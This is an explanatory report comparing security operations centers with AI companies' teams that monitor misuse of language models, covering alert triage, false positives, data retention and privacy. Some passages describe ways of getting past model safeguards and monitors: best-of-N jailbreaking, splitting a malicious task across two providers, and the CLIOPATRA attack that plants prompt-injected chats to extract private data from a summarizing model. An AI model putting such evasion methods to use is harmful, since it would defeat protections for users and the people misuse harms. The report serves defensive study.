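# What security operations centers teach about monitoring misuse of deployed language models

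## Security operations centers and the teams that watch for misuse of language models

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers and networks for attacks, investigates suspicious activity and responds to it. Businesses, universities and government agencies run their own SOCs or pay an outside firm for the service. According to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide for the people who run SOCs, there are thousands of these centers, and no two have quite the same structure.

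Companies that offer large language models have built similar teams. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, watch how people use their models and act against users who use them for fraud, hacking, weapons work or threats of violence. The companies give these teams names such as safeguards, trust and safety, and threat intelligence, but this report calls them all misuse-monitoring teams. They deal with people misusing a model, which is a separate problem from a model misbehaving on its own.

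A team that monitors language models for misuse seems to have a lot to learn from security operations centers (SOCs), because both have to pick the few cases that matter out of a large stream of automatic warnings, with a limited number of people to read them. Researchers have also studied SOCs closely, through interviews, alert logs and experiments, while most public information about misuse monitoring comes from the companies that do it. But a SOC guards its own organization's machines, while an AI company watches its own customers, mostly by examining what they write, so practices that work for a SOC may not work for misuse monitoring.

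### One alert, from rule to closed ticket

An employee's account signs in from Seattle and from Moscow, an hour and 45 minutes apart. Nobody can travel that fast, so someone may have stolen the password. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) gave simulated alarms of this kind to volunteers at a university playing junior security analysts. Real security operations centers handle the same kind of alarm, which they usually call "impossible travel".

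Software does the first part of the work. Most SOCs have a central system for security information and event management (SIEM). It collects logs from firewalls, antivirus programs, servers and other sources, converts them to one format and looks for events, or combinations of events, that match a rule (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022, *99% False Positives*). Here the rule is roughly that one user has logged in from two places in less time than the journey between them takes. A match produces an automatic notice, called an alert. Microsoft sells a detection of this type. According to its guide *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, the software spends seven days learning where a new user normally signs in. It ignores the pair of logins if the organization has marked both addresses as safe, but still raises the alert if only one of them is.

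The alert then goes to a junior analyst for triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to dismiss, those to act on and those to investigate further. In Layman and Roden's example, the analyst has very little information. The past 24 hours show four successful logins and one failed login from Seattle, and eleven successful and three failed logins from Moscow, all through ordinary telecom providers. A virtual private network (VPN) routes traffic through a computer somewhere else and can make a person in Seattle appear to be in Moscow, but the estimated chance that the user was on one is 0%.

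Analysts usually have a playbook for this, a written procedure for one type of alert or incident. The volunteers' playbook had a level of concern for each city and a table of typical travel times. There is no innocent explanation in the Seattle and Moscow record, so it is sensible to escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more expertise or authority. Many SOCs also grade each case by how much harm it could do, and this severity tier determines who handles the case and how fast.

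A more senior analyst now looks for context. Did the account download a large volume of files from the new location? Has it set off other alerts? Microsoft's guide also suggests asking the employee's manager whether the employee is traveling. There are three usual endings:

- The location makes no sense for this person. The analyst suspends the account, marks it as compromised and resets the password.
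- The employee really did travel. A phone in airplane mode can stay connected to the company's mail system on one side of the journey and reconnect on the other, and the rule sees two logins too close together. The analyst dismisses the alert.
- The traffic came through an approved company VPN that nobody had labeled. The analyst dismisses the alert and adds the VPN's addresses to the system, so that the same thing does not set off the rule next week.

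The analyst records the outcome and closes the ticket, the SOC's running record of the case.

Adding the VPN's addresses is a small example of detection engineering, the work of writing and adjusting rules. Vendors do it on a larger scale. Microsoft cut false positives from its impossible-travel rule by almost 75% by excluding failed logins, suppressing more VPN traffic and making some other changes.

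Analysts use different terms for alerts that don't reveal a successful attack. A false alarm is an alert raised when the event the rule looks for did not occur. A benign trigger correctly matched its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organization has chosen to keep. An attack attempt is real hostile activity that failed to achieve its aim. The distinctions are not always clear. The unlabeled VPN fits the definition of a benign trigger quite well, since the rule did match, but Microsoft's guide lists it under false positives.

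### The people in a SOC

Security operations centers usually organize their analysts into tiers. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, describe tier 1 analysts as typically junior and inexperienced. They see every incoming alert first, and most are not worth escalating. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts take the hardest cases. Some descriptions add a tier 4 for the manager. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) points out that no formal standard defines these tiers, although they are a common convention in job advertisements and vendors' documents.

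Engineers and threat hunters work partly outside the analyst tiers. Engineers maintain the SIEM and its rules. *Towards a Cognitive-Support Tool for Threat Hunters* (2026) defines threat hunting as looking for attackers whom automated detection missed. Hunters start without an alert, and in many SOCs the tier 3 analysts do this work.

These teams can be small. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), worked with a commercial SOC that has seven permanent employees, four of whom do the monitoring. Every semester it takes on between two and nine master's students as tier 1 interns. They train for two weeks, with eight classroom sessions and practice on alerts under an experienced analyst, then start classifying alerts for paying clients. They must escalate anything related to a successful attack and dismiss the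 rest, including failed attacks on machines that face the internet. Repeatedly handling alerts that lead to nothing can wear down an analyst's attention and judgment, an effect known as alert fatigue.

Responding to a successful attack is quite different from resetting a password. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed an attack at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a SOC of nine people looks after a network with more than 17,000 active users. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a badly configured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to it, then used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. The analysts cut the server off, opened a ticket, confirmed that the download was malicious and suspended related servers. They could do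 all this because the machines belonged to their institution.

Four ratios describe how well any such detection works, in a SOC or at an AI company. The base rate is the share of all activity, flagged or not, that is attack or misuse. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that raise an alert. The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that the detector flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which Layman and Roden call the "false alarm rate", but the two can differ greatly.

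### One flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives the fullest public description of how misuse monitoring gets from a flag to a decision. It is mainly about violence. In an invented case of that kind, a ChatGPT user spends a week complaining bitterly about a former boss, asks how to find out when someone leaves work, and then asks what the guards at a certain office building can see from their desk. Any one of these messages could come from a novelist, or from someone having a bad month.

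OpenAI uses several automated tools to check users' content and behavior. Classifiers score a message, conversation or account for signs of misuse. Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a question in steps before answering, assess what users have written. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material, and blocklists catch anything that matches a listed item. Hash matching and blocklists work only on material that someone has already identified. They would miss the invented user, whose sentences are new, so a classifier or a reasoning model would have to detect the pattern across the week. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists reports from users and notices from outsiders as sources of cases.

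Flagged exchanges go to a reviewer, the AI company's counterpart to the SOC analyst. OpenAI's reviewers are trained in its policies, work in secure systems and have limited access to user information. They look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's behavior over time, because the automated tools may detect a worrying signal but miss what the person meant. The reviewer can dismiss the case, lower its priority, escalate it for more detailed human review, or find that the user broke the rules.

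When an offense calls for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the overall risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria", with help from experts in mental health and behavior on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people. A report from the company to the police or another outside authority is called a referral. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible so that it can refer a case even if the user hasn't specified a target, a weapon and a date.

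OpenAI's process closely resembles the handling of the Seattle and Moscow alert. Both involve automatic detection, a first human look, escalation of the hard cases, and a choice between dismissing the case and cutting off access. OpenAI's account lacks the detail that makes Microsoft's guide usable by an outsider. It doesn't give the criteria, the number of reviewers, or how long a case waits. The Pulitzer Center story *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

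### Investigations at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about its investigators, who deal with organized and persistent misuse and resemble a SOC's threat hunters more than its tier 1 analysts. Jacob Klein, who leads them, came from outside SOCs. According to his speaker biography for the RSA Conference, a security industry event, he built a trust and safety organization at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and worked in threat intelligence at Google.

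Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the team's process in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case in the company's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), goes through all six.

Anthropic's investigators acted on a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks the Russian mercenary group. They found that a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts and posts for a local radio station, write staff contracts, and forge government documents. They linked the person to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner organization that Anthropic believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023. Anthropic removed the account and the organization behind it, built automated detections based on the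 operation's habits, and published the case.

SOC analysts would recognize nearly all of this, but attribution probably matters more in monitoring language models. An analyst can reset a stolen password without learning who stole it, while whether a stream of political articles is misuse may depend on who ordered them and whether readers know who did.

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven harm areas:

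- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- development of conventional weapons
- distillation, which is the use of one model's answers to train another

The actors behind the cases include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so the list is a poor guide to what a reviewer ordinarily sees. It also has no heading for a lone person planning violence, the subject of OpenAI's April account.

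### Where the two jobs differ

**The monitored person is a customer.** In the impossible-travel case, the account's owner is probably the victim, and the analyst can ask the owner's manager. A reviewer at an AI company is usually looking at the suspect. There is often no manager to call, and asking the user would warn them. The reviewer may not even know who the user is, because the operators in Anthropic's cases hid their identities with VPNs, foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts. The reviewer's company also has less authority. A SOC gets its powers from the organization it protects, ideally through a charter signed by executives, whereas an AI company's power over a user comes from its terms of service and covers only the user's access.

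Sometimes the customer whose account is misused is a victim, like an employee whose password is stolen. In one group of Anthropic's cases, attackers stole a customer's API key, the code that lets the customer's software use a model, and used it against other organizations for about three weeks.

Teams that watch for misuse of language models work mostly from written text. An analyst in a security operations center (SOC) can check the time and place of a login, but a request to translate a text, modify some code or build a website can be worded identically whether it is routine work or one step in a fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a "meaningful share" of threat activity in this gray zone. More context helps, but it means reading more of what a customer wrote, possibly in confidence. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, leave records of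 commands that look more like a SOC's logs.

**The company controls the tool.** A SOC can block an attacker's address but can't change the attacker's software. An AI company can train its model to refuse, change its safeguards or cut off access to the model. In the Central African case, a user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the user switched to anonymous sources and carried on. A refusal can therefore be a useful signal for the monitoring team even when it doesn't stop the user. Banning users has a drawback that blocking an address mostly lacks, because the company can no longer monitor users who move to another company's model.

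**The harm from misuse usually falls on someone other than the AI company.** Distillation is an exception, because it harms the company itself. In most other cases the damage is to a stranger's bank account, network or body, where the company can't observe it. Anthropic sometimes detects an operation while its makers are still writing the material, and can stop it before it reaches an audience. But it often can't tell how much harm was done. The operators of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia had a dashboard showing engagement figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not independently check. The analysts in Illinois could take their own server offline and examine it, whereas an AI company that wants to protect a victim has to identify the victim and then persuade someone else to act.

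## What the monitors can see

In security work, a monitoring team has visibility into activity that leaves a record it is allowed to read. A SOC mostly struggles to get the records. An AI company normally has a record of everything that passes through its models, so it is limited mostly by which records its monitoring team is allowed to read and by how much users do elsewhere.

### How a SOC builds its view

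Most of a SOC's logs come from networks, computers and identity systems. Network devices record which computers connected to which addresses, when, and how much data moved. Software on laptops and servers records the programs that ran and the files they changed. Identity systems record logins, failed logins and changes to accounts. Each kind of log covers things the others miss. For example, because most web traffic is encrypted, a network log may show only that a server contacted an unfamiliar address, while the server's own log contains the command that opened the connection.

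Many SOCs use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques that real attackers have used, to find out what they would miss. The catalog sorts techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting in, stealing passwords or moving data out, and describes each one and how defenders can detect it. Engineers tag each of their detection rules with the technique it should catch, then look for techniques that have no rule. They can close some of these gaps by writing a new rule, but others require a log that the SOC doesn't collect, which may mean buying software or persuading another department to turn logging on.

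A filled square on a coverage chart means only that somebody wrote a rule for that type of attack. A password-guessing rule that counts failed logins on one account will miss an attacker who tries a single common password on a thousand accounts. A rule also produces no alerts when a server stops sending logs, which looks to the SOC as if nothing is happening. Careful teams therefore check that every source is still sending logs, and run harmless versions of attacks to see whether an alert appears.

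### What passes through a model

An AI company receives users' prompts and files, the model's answers, and the calls that an agent makes to outside tools. It also has account details, payment details and the network address each user connects from. Business customers usually connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs, according to its API documentation. When an agent works on a user's own computer, the AI company receives the commands the model wrote and whatever results the user's software sends back, but it doesn't see the rest of the machine.

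One romance scam in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a threat report from February, gives a good idea of how far these records reach. The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, targeted men in Indonesia. OpenAI divides such scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money, and one can go through them much as a SOC goes through ATT&CK:

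- **Ping:** OpenAI had the promotional text for a fake dating service. The ads themselves ran on social media.
- **Zing:** It had messages that the scammers wrote or translated with ChatGPT. The conversations with victims took place on Telegram.
- **Sting:** It had some of the demands for money. The victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet.

OpenAI could also see the scammers' paperwork, which a bank or a social network probably never would. The scammers asked ChatGPT for daily reports that gave every victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer." From these inputs, OpenAI inferred that the group may have been handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify either figure. OpenAI would have learned much less if the group had kept its books in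 a spreadsheet.

### Work done elsewhere

Once a user copies an answer out of the chat window, the company has to search for it as any outsider would. In another of OpenAI's cases, a user linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar generated seven posts with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, under six different accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57, probably because the accounts had different numbers of followers. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts.

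Users can also take their work to another model. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterward became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, attached to memes that had very few views and did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

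The user's other reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of models. OpenAI concluded that threat actors typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages of their work. Two years of cases support the conclusion about ordinary tools. The evidence that threat actors use several models is thinner, because OpenAI learned about DeepSeek and Qwen only because the user had ChatGPT edit the reports. OpenAI can't tell from its cases how common the practice is, and they probably understate it.

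DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on private hardware. When someone does, the developer receives no prompts or account details and cannot ban the user. The developer's monitoring team cannot see any of this use, whatever its data retention policy.

When access to a model is resold, the AI company still receives every prompt, but the name and payment card on the account belong to the reseller. A firm that builds a writing app on the model may send all its users' requests through one account, so thousands of people appear to the company as a single customer. Unauthorized resellers do the same for people whom the company has banned or doesn't serve, sometimes with stolen API keys.

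### Whose records they are

A SOC mostly watches employees, under a workplace policy that allows it. Even so, many organizations choose not to decrypt staff traffic to banks and health services. By contrast, many of an AI company's customers write from home about their health, their marriages or a client's secrets. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that people's AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive they will ever have, and compared using them to talking to a doctor or a lawyer.

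Companies limit the intrusion partly by deleting data. OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a similar limit for API customers, with similar exceptions. For consumers, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes chats from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes them. But if automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. There is no stated exception for chats that a reviewer later clears, so Anthropic could keep a harmless chat just as long if it was flagged by mistake.

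### Zero data retention

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the AI company stores neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) explains what monitoring remains. Automated systems still evaluate each interaction and can send OpenAI a signal about the type of activity involved. OpenAI's staff can't read the text, even when the system flags it. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

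Checking interactions one at a time misses anything that shows up only in combination. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards.

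Anthropic responded by ending zero retention for its strongest models. From June 9, 2026, every organization using Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, the company said it expected customers to dislike the rule and that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

OpenAI instead introduced Private Safety Processing in an August post. The system looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps the text. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by the consultancy Convective, summarizes the technical guide. When a classifier refers an exchange, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage, where it must stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference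 to the storage location. It receives the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and may choose to share more. The rollout to API customers began on September 22.

OpenAI's documentation now describes six arrangements for API customers, and the exception for flagged images applies to all of them:

| Arrangement | Text available for monitoring | Who can read it |
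|---|---|---|
| Standard logs | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None in the monitoring logs, though some API features may still store text in order to work | Nobody at OpenAI through those logs |
| Zero data retention | None after processing | Nobody at OpenAI |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled exchanges, in the customer's storage | The customer |
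| Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Exchanges that classifiers flag | OpenAI |

If a customer has zero retention, OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for it and impose either of the last two instead. Safety Retention is for investigating or preventing severe risks. OpenAI has to give the customer written notice first, which could alert a customer suspected of misuse.

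Anthropic soon took a similar approach. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 organizations, that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and the customer's staff receive the flags. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, until that system is ready, eligible organizations can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications, though real-time classifiers still run on that traffic.

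These designs leave the investigation to the customer. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argued that zero retention moves the forensic burden without removing it. That seems fine for a bank with a stolen key or a rogue employee, since the bank has a security team and good reason to investigate. It works badly when the customer is the criminal, because the detailed alert then goes to the person it is about. OpenAI could still act on the category and severity, but it couldn't read the content behind them. Both companies reduce this danger by deciding which customers are eligible.

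### Summaries in place of conversations

A company can also try to learn what its users are doing without having staff read individual chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this. A model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A second model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and analysts see only those that pass a further check for private information.

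Clio cost about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. It put 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics in the right category. It also found misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. For example, Anthropic banned a network of automated accounts that Clio found using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines.

The rule about small clusters protects privacy but also removes rare cases, so one person planning an attack would normally not appear in Clio's summaries. A spam network is easy to see in them, and Clio is good at discovering types of misuse that nobody had thought to look for.

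Its privacy protections were also weaker than they first looked. Tamkin and colleagues had audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the clusters, but nobody in that audit tried to extract any. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system in *CLIOPATRA*, using synthetic medical chats mixed with real conversations on other subjects. Their attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker writes a fake chat that resembles the target's and contains hidden instructions for the summarizing model. They submit one copy fewer than the minimum cluster size, so the cluster survives only if the target's real chat joins it. The cluster's description can then reveal the disease. This worked for up to 65% of targets, and the attacker's confident answers were almost never wrong. The attack succeeded less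 often when the system analyzed more chats at once.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and restrictions on access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that let outside researchers use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that outside testers had failed to reidentify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't consider a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants chats before a study. They favor formal guarantees, which another system, Urania, provides. Differential privacy, the best-known kind, mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the published result, so it would make the lone offender even harder to find.

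### How much monitoring is justified

Civil libertarians can point out that most people whose conversations a company scans have done nothing wrong. If these people think a stranger might read what they write, they may be less frank about an illness or a legal problem, where frankness helps most. Stored conversations are also available to people outside the monitoring team. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI asked a court to make the company keep all user content indefinitely. OpenAI fought the demand. It didn't affect API customers with zero retention.

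The companies reply that software does most of the reading. At Anthropic, under the 30-day rule, staff can't open a business customer's retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These restrictions protect well against nosy employees, but much less against courts and governments, which can demand whatever records exist.

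The safety case is that the victims of misuse never agreed to anything, and that an attacker who knows a system judges each request alone can defeat it by splitting up the task. Skeptics can fairly ask how often that happens. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers its Mythos and Fable models, but only one case in the company's September misuse report, a case of illicit distillation, involved models of that class. Having so few cases may be good news, since those models also have stronger safeguards, but it leaves little public evidence on whether the rule catches anything. Still, splitting up a task takes an attacker almost no effort, so it would be strange to wait for statistics before guarding against it.

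Letting business customers control their own storage seems to address most of both concerns, but ordinary users have no such protection. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible enterprise and API customers, and Axios notes that people on its consumer plans keep their existing data settings. The design would be hard to extend to them because an individual has no security team, and sending the alert to the suspect would be useless. The civil-liberties case is therefore strongest for consumers, whose conversations are often the most personal.

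### One task, two providers

Suppose an attacker wants to break into a medical supplier and splits the requests in Houze's example between two model providers. The attacker asks one provider's model about known weaknesses in the supplier's software. The attacker then asks the other provider's model what security tools usually notice, and requests a script that copies folders every night. System administrators ask for such things all the time. Neither provider has a reason to flag its half, and keeping logs for 30 days doesn't help when the other half is on the other provider's servers.

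Companies that monitor misuse mostly share findings about actors they have already caught. Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate, and both it and OpenAI publish case studies. This can work well. The user behind the Takaichi campaign mentioned a website that OpenAI had already tied to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation that Meta had publicly attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Anthropic watched a suspected Russian espionage group use Claude to build and run its tools, while Microsoft separately described how the same method of attack delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Some shared details go out of date quickly. The espionage group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a list of known files would soon be useless.

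Sharing would help with the divided task if one provider had already banned the attacker for something else and the attacker then used the same email address, payment card or web domain with the other provider. Sharing a description of the method could also help both providers recognize it next time. Neither kind of sharing helps against a careful new attacker, because neither provider has found anything to share.

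The providers could go further and compare weak signals, using scrambled identifiers to check whether the same person had set off faint warnings at both. That might link the two halves of the work, but only if the attacker used the same identity with both providers and each half produced some signal. The companies would also be sharing suspicions about many innocent customers. Pooling the conversations themselves would recover more, but few customers would accept the loss of privacy, and it would be incompatible with zero retention. If the attacker did half the work on a privately run open-weight model, no second provider would have data to share.

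The attacker has to combine the two halves at the supplier, by using the weakness and running the script there. The supplier's SOC may miss this, as network alerts miss some real attacks, but it has logs from the machines involved and doesn't need to know which model wrote the code. A provider with only a vague suspicion might therefore do more good by warning the likely target than by asking a competitor.

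## Alerts, false positives and base rates

Most alerts in a SOC lead to nothing, and analysts often label them all false positives, whether they are false alarms, benign triggers or attack attempts. Each kind needs a different fix, and a team that counts them together can't tell whether its detection is bad or its users are just doing unusual things.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

A lead analyst at a British SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," and added that the team had to look at them anyway. The researchers surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. Fourteen of the survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Their estimates of the problem's size varied widely, with one saying that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat and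 another that 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

The interviews showed that many of these alerts were accurate but benign triggers, which an incident responder at a Bulgarian SOC believed to be the most common kind of alarm. Outdated Java is a common cause. A manager at another SOC explained that the detection rules correctly identify vulnerable versions, but so many companies run them that the rules produce a large number of alerts. Elsewhere, analysts investigated a large amount of unusual network traffic before learning that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

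Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most so-called false positives are benign triggers. This is plausible, but their interviews are weak evidence. One person gave the 99% figure, and another, in a different SOC, judged that benign triggers predominate. Both were speaking from experience, without a count. The sample was also small, mostly British, and recruited through the researchers' contacts.

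The distinction is useful mainly because it helps a SOC decide what to fix. A false alarm means the rule needs improving, while a benign trigger means the SOC needs a better record of what is normal at that site, since loosening the rule might hide real attacks elsewhere. Some alerts are hard to classify. One SOC had a customer who sold folding tables, apparently under the name "drop table", which is also the database command that deletes a table. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database. The alert looks like a benign trigger because the words matched the rule exactly, but it also looks like a false alarm because nobody had sent a database command. The SOC felt it couldn't turn the rule off, presumably because the rule might also catch a real attack.

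Three years earlier, by contrast, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reported that none of the 18 SOC analysts and managers interviewed considered false positives in automatic detection a major issue. Their most common complaint was poor visibility of the network and its devices, though five had serious concerns about large volumes of unfiltered, uncorrelated alerts.

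Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explain this finding, and they attribute it largely to how practitioners use the term "false positive". Practitioners who know that a tool did exactly what its rule required may not call the result a false positive, even if they get far too many alerts. This explanation fits the five people who complained to Kokulu and colleagues about volume, but it fits the later survey less well. That survey defined a false positive strictly, as detecting a security event when there wasn't one, and most respondents still said that their tools often produced them. They may have skimmed the definition, or strict false alarms may be common too.

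Alahmadi and colleagues also proposed five properties that help an analyst judge an alarm quickly:

- **Reliable:** the detector looks for a specific malicious activity, avoids clues that soon change, such as attackers' domain names, and learns from analysts' corrections.
- **Explainable:** the alarm gives the reason it fired. Analysts said they lost respect for commercial tools that hide their logic.
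- **Analytical:** the system supports the analyst's own reasoning, for example by letting the analyst query related data.
- **Contextual:** the alarm takes account of the customer's circumstances. One analyst had investigated a suspicious lack of traffic on a Friday before learning that the customer didn't work on Fridays.
- **Transferable:** the organization can adapt the detector to its own network.

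The researchers drew these design recommendations from the interviews and did not test them. Most seem just as sensible for misuse monitoring. A reviewer who receives only a score of 0.93 for "weapons" has no explanation to check, and under a zero-retention contract may have no context either.

### Counting alerts at one research center

Earlier researchers relied on impressions, but Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million alerts that the network monitoring tool at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications produced between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020. The tool averaged 134,738 alerts a day before the gap and 24,965 a day after it, when the SOC had better rules. By then the SOC also had a system that automatically blocked some attackers and dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine, or about 1,500 each.

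The researchers worked with the center's analysts to sort the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts | Number of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 49% | 7.1 million |
| Attack attempts | 27% | 3.9 million |
| Unknown | 24% | 3.4 million |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |

The figure for benign triggers is a minimum, because the researchers counted only alerts with clear evidence of a harmless cause. About 2.7 million of these alerts came from outside firms that the center had asked to test or audit its security. Another 2.6 million reported failures in the logging system. Nearly all the attack attempts were scans, in which an outside computer probes many addresses for a weak one.

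The table has no row for false alarms. The researchers defined the category but couldn't confidently separate such alerts from the rest of the unknown group, which may also include attempts and even successful attacks that the SOC missed. The count therefore supports the view that benign triggers are very common, but it doesn't show how common strict false alarms are. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that one of the SOC's own staff had set up to test the blocking system and hadn't documented.

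The 1,114 alerts that make up the 0.01% came from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from the November 2021 database break-in. The other two attacks produced 12 alerts and 1 alert. The single alert concerned an internal account that was mining cryptocurrency, on a day when the tool produced almost 25,000 alerts. The number of alerts is therefore a very poor guide to the number of attacks, or to how easy each one is to find. Misuse-monitoring teams that count flagged messages face the same problem, because one persistent user could have sent most of the messages that are real misuse.

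The researchers also checked the alerts against the 11 successful attacks the SOC knew of from the whole period. Network alerts failed to reveal four of them. In all four, the attacker used a compromised account, and the activity, such as stealing a small amount of data or sending a few phishing emails, barely stood out on the network. Users reported two of these attacks, and the other two were discovered through other people or tools. One involved cryptocurrency mining, and the SOC responded by writing a new rule, which later produced the single alert about the internal account. The real share of missed attacks may be higher than 4 in 11, because the 11 include only attacks that were discovered.

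These numbers come from one unusual SOC. Researchers around the world connect to parts of the center's network, so legitimate and hostile connections can come from anywhere. A bank behind a strict firewall would probably have a different mix of connections. The data also leave out alerts from software on individual computers, which might have caught some of the four missed attacks. Yang and colleagues do not expect the results to hold for all SOCs.

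### The same classes in model use

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much saltpeter to use for curing a ham, and a classifier for explosives flags the conversation because saltpeter is also an ingredient of gunpowder. If the classifier is supposed to detect people making explosives, this is a false alarm. If it is supposed to detect any discussion of explosive ingredients, it worked correctly and the alert is a benign trigger. A SOC analyst can check whether an event met the condition written in a rule. A classifier learns from examples and produces a score, so the monitoring team has to write down what it should detect before anyone can say whether it was wrong.

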